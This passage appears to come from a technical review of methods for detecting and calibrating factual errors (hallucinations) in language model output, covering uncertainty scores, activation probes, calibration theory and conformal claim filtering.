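SAR, by contrast, raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most errors, because it gives little weight to a word if removing it barely changes the meaning of the sentence. In a biography of a Philippine politician, deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" from the name of a town made little difference, so SAR gave the name a low score. SAR will often give low scores to names with several tokens, since the remaining tokens still suggest the full name.

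### Errors late in a sentence

Likelihood scores produced most of their false alarms near the start of sentences and missed more errors towards the end, where most of the errors were. At the start, the sentence could still be about many things, so even a correct word may have a low probability. Each further word narrows the options, and by the end even a false detail can have a very high probability.

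For example, ChatGPT's biography of the footballer Fernandinho describes his move from Brazil to "Ukrainian club Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". Likelihood gave "Ukrainian club" a high uncertainty score and "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" a low one, since few Ukrainian clubs are as well known as Shakhtar. Focus gave the second part a high score too, because it carried over the uncertainty from "Ukrainian club". Fernandinho did join Shakhtar in 2005, so this looks more like a false alarm caused by a wrong label, although Yeh and colleagues count it as a success for Focus.

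The penalty in Focus reduced the number of errors missed late in sentences but increased the number of false alarms there. The formula makes this hard to avoid. Suppose every keyword has the same base score $h$ and gives all its attention to the keyword before it. With $\gamma=0.9$, the final scores are $h$, $1.9h$, $2.71h$, $3.44h$ and so on, approaching $10h$. Later keywords get higher uncertainty scores even though the model was equally uncertain about all of them.

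Real attention is more spread out, but the penalty can still overwhelm the base score. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage about C. V. Ananda Bose, which says he belonged to the Indian delegation to the United Nations in 1951 and then repeats the sentence with 1952. The second sentence had a base score of only 1.36 because it was nearly a copy of the first, but the penalty raised the score to 53.53. The second sentence was in fact wrong, but a correct sentence in the same place would also have received a large penalty.

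### Why larger models did little better

The choice of score made far more difference than the choice of model. Across the 17 models, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 for likelihood and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 both had AUROCs of 0.57 for likelihood and 0.78 for Focus. The smallest model, phi-2, had the highest AUROC for likelihood.

This is surprising because a larger model has learned more facts and should assign low probability to more of ChatGPT's errors. But learning more facts doesn't remove other sources of uncertainty, such as which of three films a biography will mention first. A larger model may also be even better at predicting how a false sentence will end.

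Model size mattered more in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Focus's score for finding inaccurate GPT-3 sentences rose from 84.3% with LLaMA 7B to 89.8% with LLaMA 30B, then stayed almost the same with LLaMA 65B. The two studies used different texts and different versions of Focus, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. Neither result suggests that a much larger model would solve the problem.

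### Combining the tokens of a name

Most names have several tokens, so a program needs a rule for combining their scores into one. Yeh and colleagues take the mean. This is less suitable when some tokens in a wrong name are more doubtful than others, as is often the case.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied responses by Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed each model's probabilities for its own text and compared tokens at different positions within the wrong passages. Entropy separated the first token of a wrong passage from correct tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was barely above 0.5.

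This makes sense because the model picks a particular answer at the first token. Once it has written "Ramos", the word "Mejia" is easy to predict, whether or not the person was born there. A mean over the whole name therefore mixes one informative score with several that carry almost no information. The penalty in Focus may help because it passes some of the first token's uncertainty to the rest of the name.

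The result may not carry over fully to factual errors in names. The responses were summaries, descriptions of data and answers based on a supplied text, and the errors were departures from that text. Wrong passages were typically six to eight tokens long, longer than most names. The first token's advantage also varied heavily between responses.

Three invented entities show how the choice of rule affects the score. The last three columns combine the negative log-likelihoods of the tokens.

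| Entity | Token probabilities | Mean | Maximum | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong town | 0.05, 0.95, 0.60, 0.98 | 0.89 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Wrong year | 0.97, 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| Correct film | 0.15, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

Averaging the token scores hides most of the difference between the wrong town and the correct film. The first token's score shows this difference but misses the wrong year completely, because the mistake is in the last two digits. The maximum score catches both the town and the year, so it is the safest of the three for a mixture of names and dates. However, it will tend to raise more false alarms on long names, which have more chances to include an improbable token.

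On whole sentences from the GPT-3 passages, the highest negative log-likelihood was better than the mean at detecting any error, but worse at the harder task of detecting sentences that were entirely wrong (35.9% against 38.9%). Yeh and colleagues report results only for the mean, so HalluEntity doesn't show which works better for entities.

None of the rules ranks the three invented entities correctly. The correct film scores higher than the wrong year in every column because the model could have mentioned other films, which lowers the film's first probability.

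## Do a model's internal states reveal invented entities?

The token probabilities used so far come at the end of a much larger calculation. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers. The numbers are called activations, and the list is called a hidden state. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers per token. Only the last layer's list is used directly to calculate the token probabilities.

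That final step can discard useful information. A model might give "Leeds" a probability of 0.40 because it has learned little about the person, or because it could just as well have written "the north of England". The activations may differ between the two cases even though the probability is the same. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect these differences.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, found that on longer answers their probes often worked best in the middle of the network rather than at the end. They suggest that the final layers mostly deal with predicting the next token, which often depends on grammar rather than facts.

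### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

To avoid sampling several answers to every new question, Kossen and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low, using the activations for a single answer. They created the training labels by sampling ten answers to each question and computing the semantic entropy, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. One version of the probe uses the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything.

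With models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, the probes separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. The highest figures are misleading because one set of biomedical questions included many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers, so a probe could do well just by recognising the type of question. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer. The model's semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimate fell too, although the probe had been trained without such passages.

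These probes also detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. On unfamiliar question sets they did better, with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher on average, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Neither kind of probe did as well as semantic entropy itself. A probe trained to predict disagreement can't be expected to catch an error that the model repeats in all ten samples, because answers like that are labeled "low" in its training data.

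### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a more specific signal using sparse autoencoders. These break a list of activations into a few active features from a much larger set. A feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

Researchers asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while another was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same two features separated known from unknown entities in all four categories.

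The features also affected the model's behavior. When the researchers raised the "unknown" feature, the chat version of the smaller model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also refused one about a famous player. Raising the "known" feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

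But a model can recognise a singer's name, and have learned a lot about the singer, and still give the wrong birth year. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, which would make probes poor at detecting common misconceptions. Ferrando and colleagues did find another feature, active on phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, that separated wrong answers from right ones in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma, though with an AUROC of only 0.73.

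### Training a probe on entities in long answers

Obeso and colleagues trained probes directly on labelled names, dates and citations. They built the training data as follows:

1. They took 2,280 prompts from LongFact, an existing set, and wrote about ten times as many of their own. The new prompts cover specialised topics, famous people, research references and landmark court cases.
2. The model being studied wrote a long answer to each prompt, with instructions to include as many specific details as possible.
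3. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entity spans, searched the web and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two both counted as wrong.
4. A program discarded any span that did not match the answer word for word, because Claude occasionally flagged text that wasn't there.

Claude was instructed to accept an entity only if it was real and correct in its sentence. The labels can therefore cover some false relations between real entities, such as Ruth Calloway teaching at Durham. When an error could not be traced to a single name, Claude sometimes marked a longer phrase. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers used in training.

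The linear probe computes the probability $p_i$ that token $i$ belongs to a wrong entity:

$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h_i+b)\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf h_i$ is the list of activations at that token, taken from a layer 95% of the way through the network. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight in $\mathbf w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This adds almost no computation to text generation, and the score is available as soon as the token is.

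The training has to deal with the problem that only part of a wrong span may be wrong. Let $y$ be 1 for a wrong entity and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell(y,p)$ be the usual penalty for a prediction, which is $-\log p$ if $y=1$ and $-\log(1-p)$ if $y=0$. The loss combines a penalty for every token with a penalty for the highest-scoring token in each span $s$:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \ell\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

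The weight $a_i$ is 10 for tokens inside entity spans and 1 for the far more common tokens outside them. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the emphasis moves from all tokens to the highest-scoring ones.

The earlier example, "born in 2002", splits into four tokens, which we can give invented probe scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90. If the year is wrong, the token penalties add up to 7.0 before weighting, almost all of it from the low scores on the three tokens that contain no error. The span penalty is only 0.11, because one high score is enough. If the year is right, the span penalty is 2.30, and training pushes the highest score down.

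Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, apply a similar idea to answers that are labeled only as a whole. Their detector learns from the highest-scoring tenth or so of the tokens in each answer, so nobody has to mark which words are wrong. Many earlier probes read a fixed position, such as the last token, which may be far from the error.

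Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights added to the layers before the probe. These weights can change the activations to make errors easier to detect, but they may also change the model's answers.

### Long answers and short ones

The table shows the AUROC of each method with Llama 3.3 70B. Neither the medical questions nor the mathematics problems were part of the training data.

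| Score | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

On long answers, the probes performed far better than the other methods. Results were similar for three other open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, using only 2,000 labelled answers for each. AUROCs for these models were 0.82–0.85 with the linear probe and 0.87–0.89 with adapters. The probes also worked about equally well on different types of entity.

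The uncertainty scores did much better on trivia. With Llama 3.1 8B, entropy even beat the linear probe, 0.94 to 0.92. This makes sense because a trivia question asks for one particular thing, so less of the model's uncertainty is about what to mention. The trivia test was also unusually easy because the researchers asked each question five times and kept only those the model always got right or always got wrong, which removed the borderline cases.

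The 0.71 figure probably understates how well semantic entropy can work on long text. Obeso and colleagues cut off the text just before each entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much they differed. After "films such as", the continuations could name ten different films and all be correct. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure for biographies avoids much of this problem by asking a separate question about each fact, but Obeso and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

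Asking the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination gave an AUROC of 0.81–0.89 on trivia and 0.58–0.68 on long answers. Training the models for this task barely helped.

The adapters improve accuracy but can make the model's output worse. In the default set-up, which only lightly discouraged changes to the model, GPT-4.1 rated the adapted Llama 3.1 8B above the original in 34% of comparisons. A stronger penalty for changing the token probabilities raised this to 53% and lowered the AUROC by only 0.004, so the stronger penalty is the better choice when using adapters.

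### Text from other models, and mathematics

A probe can also check text that its own model did not write. When Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe on another model's answers, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on its own model's answers. The probes therefore seem to respond largely to whether a statement fits what the model reading it has learned, since they can't depend entirely on uncertainty that arose while the text was being written.

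An open model could therefore check the output of a commercial model whose activations are unavailable, although this requires running a second model. However, every probe did worse on text from larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller model has not learned, which would cause false alarms.

The result on mathematics is more surprising, since the probes' training labels covered only entities. Obeso and colleagues take it as a sign that the probes detect incorrectness more generally, but solution length is a simpler explanation for some of it. Each solution's score was its highest token score, which tends to rise with length, and *TokUR* found that length alone was a competitive predictor of wrong answers to mathematics problems.

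### Errors in the labels

A human checker agreed with Claude's labels in 42 of 50 cases (84%). With so few cases, the true figure could easily be from 71% to 92%. In the planted-error test described earlier, Claude missed about a fifth of the errors (80.6% recall) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities. The test passages came from Wikipedia, so ordinary answers are probably harder to label.

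Such mistakes make it harder for any detector to get a perfect score, but they may favour the probes over the uncertainty scores. The training and test labels came from the same process, so a probe that learned to repeat Claude's mistakes would score higher. For example, Claude labelled an obscure fact as wrong if it could not find evidence, and a probe could predict this label by recognising obscurity. Relabelling 224 answers with the larger Claude Opus 4 raised the AUROC by about 0.01. This is reassuring, but two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes.

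Even if the labels are correct, the probes miss many errors. At a false positive rate of 10%, the probe with adapters found 72% of the wrong entities in long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and the linear probe found 65%. In the earlier example of 1,000 entities with 150 errors, the probe with adapters would catch 108 errors and raise 85 false alarms, for a precision of 56%.

### Stopping an answer when the score is high

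The probe runs while the model writes, so a program can stop the answer as soon as a token looks wrong. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. If the probe scored any token above 0.5, the program replaced the answer with a statement like "I don't know".

With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of questions answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and accuracy on those questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. For every 1,000 questions, this works out as:

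| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe prevented 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones, and half the remaining answers were wrong. It worked less well for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 11.3%. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of correct answers too great for practical use.

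Intervening partway through an answer might waste less than abandoning it. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a probe score above 0.7 triggers an intervention while the model is writing, up to 30 times per answer, and the model then continues writing.

### A separate model as the detector

TokenHD also scores every token, but it does not use the activations of the model that wrote the text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), Min, Pang and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to read a finished solution to a mathematics problem and mark the wrong parts. Four other models supplied the training labels, and the researchers gave more weight to those that agreed best with a small set of higher-quality labels.

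In a test on solutions by GPT-4o-mini, labeled by GPT-5 and o3, the smallest detector had an F1 of 64% on wrong solutions, up from 10% before training. The 8-billion-parameter detector scored only 65%. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, reached 55% and o4-mini 71%, but both had to write out an analysis first.

TokenHD was much weaker on unfamiliar material. The largest detector's F1 fell to 41% on mathematics solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and adding Gemini's solutions to the training data raised it only to 42%. Adding code to the training data helped more on two sets of programming problems, raising the detector's F1 from 49% to 74% on one and from 41% to 70% on the other.

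These results provide little evidence about errors in names and dates. A small model can often find a mistake in algebra by following the written steps, but it can recognise a false birthplace only if it has learned the true one or can look it up.

### New subjects and newer models

Obeso and colleagues' probes worked well on unfamiliar medical questions, but the answers were long texts like those in the training data. The probes handled a change in answer length less well. Those trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 in AUROC on short ones, while those trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, however many training examples they had. This is inconvenient because short answers are much cheaper to label.

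In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem on newer open models, including Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven question sets. When the training and test questions came from the same set, simple linear probes on raw activations were among the best, and 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for useful results. Performance dropped clearly on other question sets, particularly those with a different format, and raw activations lost most of their advantage over simpler summaries of the model's probabilities and activations.

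They then used probes trained on the question sets to judge claims in long texts about people, films, cities and other subjects, written by three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The results were modest, and some were close to guessing. The best probes were among the strongest methods on Qwen3 8B, but on Gemma and Llama, scores that needed no training were often as good or better. The probes needed only one answer, whereas semantic entropy used five.

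Other studies found that probes transfer poorly. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained two kinds of probe on two question sets and tested them on a third with Gemma 3 12B, and both did badly overall. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested detectors based on individual neurons in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters across six subject areas, and concluded that different subjects involve different neurons. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) suggests that a new subject or task is a bigger obstacle than a new model. Its detector's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.81 on text from models left out of the training data, but was 0.74 or 0.63 when the training and test data came from different collections.

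More complicated probes are unlikely to fix this. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small neural network found invented entities better than a linear probe did. But Srey and colleagues found that such networks added little when the activations were already informative, and generally did worse on new question sets. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) suggests why linear probes do so well. In models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, right and wrong answers differed mainly in their average activations, which a linear probe can detect. The direction of the difference varied by subject, however, so a probe needs new labelled examples for each. It is still unknown whether this pattern holds in models with 400 billion parameters or more.

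## Are the scores calibrated, and how do they become decisions?

Most of the results so far are AUROCs, which measure only how well a score ranks answers. Someone deciding whether to trust a birth date needs to know the chance that it is wrong, and only a calibrated score gives this.

### Measuring calibration

The usual test sorts answers into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin $b$ out of a total of $N$:

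$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b)-\text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.9 and gets 70 right, and another 100 at confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and overconfident bins fall below it, as the first group does here.

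Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 reduces the ECE to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.55 because the answers are still in the same order. Giving all 200 answers a confidence of 0.65 also reduces the ECE to zero, since 130 of them are right, but the AUROC falls to 0.5. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, compare this to a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day, which is calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

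ECE also depends on the bins. If 80 answers in the first group and 70 in the second were right, the ECE would be 0.10 with a bin for each group but zero with a single bin, because one group's overconfidence would cancel out the other's underconfidence.

Many uncertainty scores are not probabilities. A semantic entropy of 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance of error, and perplexity and Focus can be far above 1. To interpret such a score, someone has to label a set of answers and check how often answers with similar scores were wrong. P(True) and probe outputs range from 0 to 1, but they are not necessarily calibrated.

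### Why pretraining encourages calibration

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-likelihood of the training text. This penalises misplaced confidence. If the only outcomes are "right" and "wrong", a confidence of 0.9 in answers that are right 70% of the time gives an average loss of 0.76 per answer, while a confidence of 0.7 gives 0.61. The model can therefore reduce its loss by lowering its confidence, without learning new facts.

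Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn this idea into a short proof. They take the set $\mathcal T$ of responses that the model considers more likely than some threshold, multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. At $s=1$, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the loss has the size

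$$\delta=|\hat p(\mathcal T)-p(\mathcal T)|$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's distribution and $p$ is that of the training text. If the model puts 50% of its probability on $\mathcal T$ but only 40% of the text belongs there, slightly reducing those probabilities will lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should finish training with a small $\delta$.

This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold, and a model that gave every response the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero. It also compares the model with its training text, not with the world, so a calibrated model can still repeat a popular misconception.

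### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must make some factual errors even if its training text contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

The proof relies on the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in the data. About 20% of further statements will then be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for such statements, but it cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

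Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{|\mathcal E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here sr is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question is answered only once in the data, and $|\mathcal E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Suppose there are 100 million examples about birthdays, sr is 20% and $\delta$ is zero. Then at least 18% of responses will be wrong. With a million examples, the minimum is 8%. For the capitals of countries, which appear many times, sr is close to zero and the formula gives no useful minimum.

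The theorem does not imply that these errors are hard to detect. Uncertainty scores should work best on them, because a calibrated model that has never seen someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1/365. The entropy would be 5.9 nats, and repeated answers would nearly always differ. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reports that the 600-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

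### What the theorems assume

The original proof assumes that the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that everything in them is true, that each contains at most one of the facts in question, and that the model writes without a prompt. Most of these assumptions make errors less likely, so the model should make more errors under real conditions.

The theorem also assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones and that all the statements missing from the training data are about equally likely to be true. Birthdays fit these assumptions well. Birthplaces fit less well, because a person's name and nationality make some towns more likely than others. Arithmetic doesn't fit at all, because a model can learn the rules.

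The theorem also doesn't explain invented citations. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so most titles should appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent citations because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, which are simple enough to control fully. The models predicted each item in a film record from the item before it. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to 50%. This smaller increase is consistent with the theorem because the models also became less calibrated.

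Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, a badly calibrated model might avoid errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a trivial example, a program with a database of answers and a calculator that replies "I don't know" to everything else. Miao and Kearns tried a more practical approach, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the model overconfident about them. This cut false output by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested. However, it also makes the model's probabilities less reliable as measures of confidence, and so less useful for detecting errors.

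Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that giving up calibration is not enough if the model still makes statements that are missing from its training data. If such statements take up a share $g(U)$ of its output, the expected share of false output is at least

$$g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{|U|}\right)$$

where $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ is the number of statements missing from the data. For birthdays, $K/|U|$ is about 1/365. A model that devoted 30% of its output to birthdays it had never seen would therefore produce at least 29.9% false statements on average.

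This proof also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A calculator is a counterexample, because it can correctly add two numbers that no one has added before. Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment in which they trained small models on 2,350 customer reviews. It provides little evidence about facts, because the judges decided only whether each output could be a review, not whether it was true.

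### Before and after post-training

Early tests of calibration used multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single token such as "B" and that token's probability can serve as the confidence. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger pretrained models were well calibrated on these questions if the prompt listed the options in a suitable format. Models trained further on human feedback were overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this.

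OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made a similar comparison on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. Kalai and Vempala, who reprint the report's two diagrams, point out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration of the facts in generated text.

Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, can damage calibration because it rewards good answers instead of accurate probabilities. Suppose a model's best guess for a birthplace is Leeds, with a 60% chance of being right. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives Leeds a probability of 0.6. If the reward is one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the best policy is to answer Leeds every time. The probability of Leeds then rises towards 1, and the disagreement between repeated answers disappears.

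### Calibration over meanings

Outside multiple-choice tests, one answer can have many wordings, so the calibration of individual tokens is not enough. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and measured calibration over the groups. Semantic confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer.

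More than 650 experiments tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of trivia questions and SimpleQA. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, whether they replied with a phrase or a full sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters did well. A small model gets more answers wrong, but it can be calibrated if its samples disagree more often.

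Many post-trained models were overconfident, but the type of post-training mattered. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the version trained to imitate example answers, still using cross-entropy, was better calibrated than the version that was then trained further on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

Step-by-step reasoning also damaged calibration on mathematics, though it made pretrained models underconfident rather than overconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when many samples disagreed with it.

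Nakkiran and colleagues attribute these results to what the model can predict before it starts writing. If the model is overconfident in "Paris", training has to reduce the probability of every way of giving that answer, starting with the first token. This is easy only if the model can already estimate, from the question alone, how often it will answer Paris. On a hard mathematics problem, it usually can't make that estimate until it has worked through the steps.

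They tested this by training small adapters to predict the distribution of a model's own final answers directly from the question. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were better calibrated in the cases where this distribution was easier to learn. The full explanation is still a conjecture. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no easy improvements of a certain kind remain in its loss, but they have only partial proofs that pretraining finds these improvements.

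Estimating semantic confidence from a small number of samples makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, the more frequent answer will make up an average of 62% of the samples when there are ten, and 56% when there are 50.

A well-calibrated model still makes confident errors. Among 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, it should get about ten wrong, and the score cannot show which ones.

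### Temperature scaling

The simplest fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularised in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It uses the same temperature $T$ as sampling, but with $T$ set to the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of labelled examples. A $T$ above 1 reduces overconfidence.

A single temperature can't correct every calibration error. In the example of 200 answers, suppose the confidence comes from a choice between "true" and "false". A temperature of 2.59 lowers 0.9 to 0.7, which is calibrated, but it also lowers 0.6 to 0.54, even though 0.6 was already calibrated. The ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.03, and the AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the answers does not change.

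With more than two possible answers, temperature scaling can also change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question has two candidate answers with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and another has a leading answer at 0.55 and nine others at 0.05 each. At temperature 1, the model is more confident about the first question. At 0.5, its confidence is 0.69 for the first and 0.93 for the second.

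Changing the temperature can improve both calibration and discrimination, as Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. They tested several measures of confidence over groups of answers with the same meaning. Commonly used fixed temperatures gave poor calibration and discrimination. Fitting a single temperature to data improved both, along with the entropy computed from the groups, and worked better than more flexible ways of adjusting the token probabilities.

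The accuracy of any such correction depends on the labelled examples used to make it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model that assesses a patient and assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". Rewording the prompt might change these to 0.20 and 0.40. Grouping the two phrases gives 0.60 with either prompt, but the actual chance that the case is urgent might be 0.51. Estimating that chance requires other cases with known answers.

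In Dixon's experiments with two models, calibrated estimates were largely stable when the prompt was paraphrased, but they still changed with the order of the evidence. Dixon recommends using the estimates only for the kinds of cases that have been tested, and otherwise asking for more evidence or a human review.

### Removing doubtful claims

Conformal methods offer a guarantee instead of a better probability. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove doubtful claims from an answer until what remains has a promised chance of being entirely correct. For a promise of 90%, the procedure works like this:

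1. Collect 99 answers, split them into claims, and give each claim a confidence score.
2. Have people label every claim as true or false.
3. For each answer, record the score of its most confident false claim, or zero if it has none.
4. Sort these 99 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff.
5. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above the cutoff.

If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest-confidence false claim is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the cutoff, in which case the procedure removes every false claim. In general, with $n$ labelled answers and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With fewer than nine labelled answers, the procedure can guarantee a 90% success rate only by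 deleting every claim.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated or useless, because the method then removes almost everything, and an empty answer contains no false claims. When the scores separate true claims from false ones better, the method keeps more of the answer. Mohri and Hashimoto report that their method kept most of the original output at guaranteed levels of 80–90%.

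The guarantee mainly requires that the labelled answers and the new ones come from the same mixture of questions, prompts and models. A cutoff based on biographies of footballers has no guarantee for biographies of chemists, or for biographies of footballers after a model update. The labels must also be correct. If annotators miss some errors, the guarantee covers only the errors they would have found.

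Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over all questions. If 80% of the questions are about famous people and 20% about obscure ones, answers could be error-free 95% of the time for the first group and only 70% for the second, and the average would still be 90%. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) makes the cutoff depend on features of the question, so the guarantee can also hold within chosen groups. It also lets the guaranteed level vary between questions, because a fixed level can remove too many claims from a difficult answer.

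Removing one claim may also leave others without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles et al., 2025) adapts the method to reasoning by keeping a step only if the earlier steps it depends on are also kept.

### Choosing a threshold

If the probability of error is calibrated, the best threshold for checking a name depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed error does. If looking up a name takes two minutes and missing an error wastes 40 minutes on average, any name with more than a 5% chance of being wrong is worth checking. If the model is overconfident and gives a 2% chance of error when the true chance is 10%, the same rule will skip names that someone should check.

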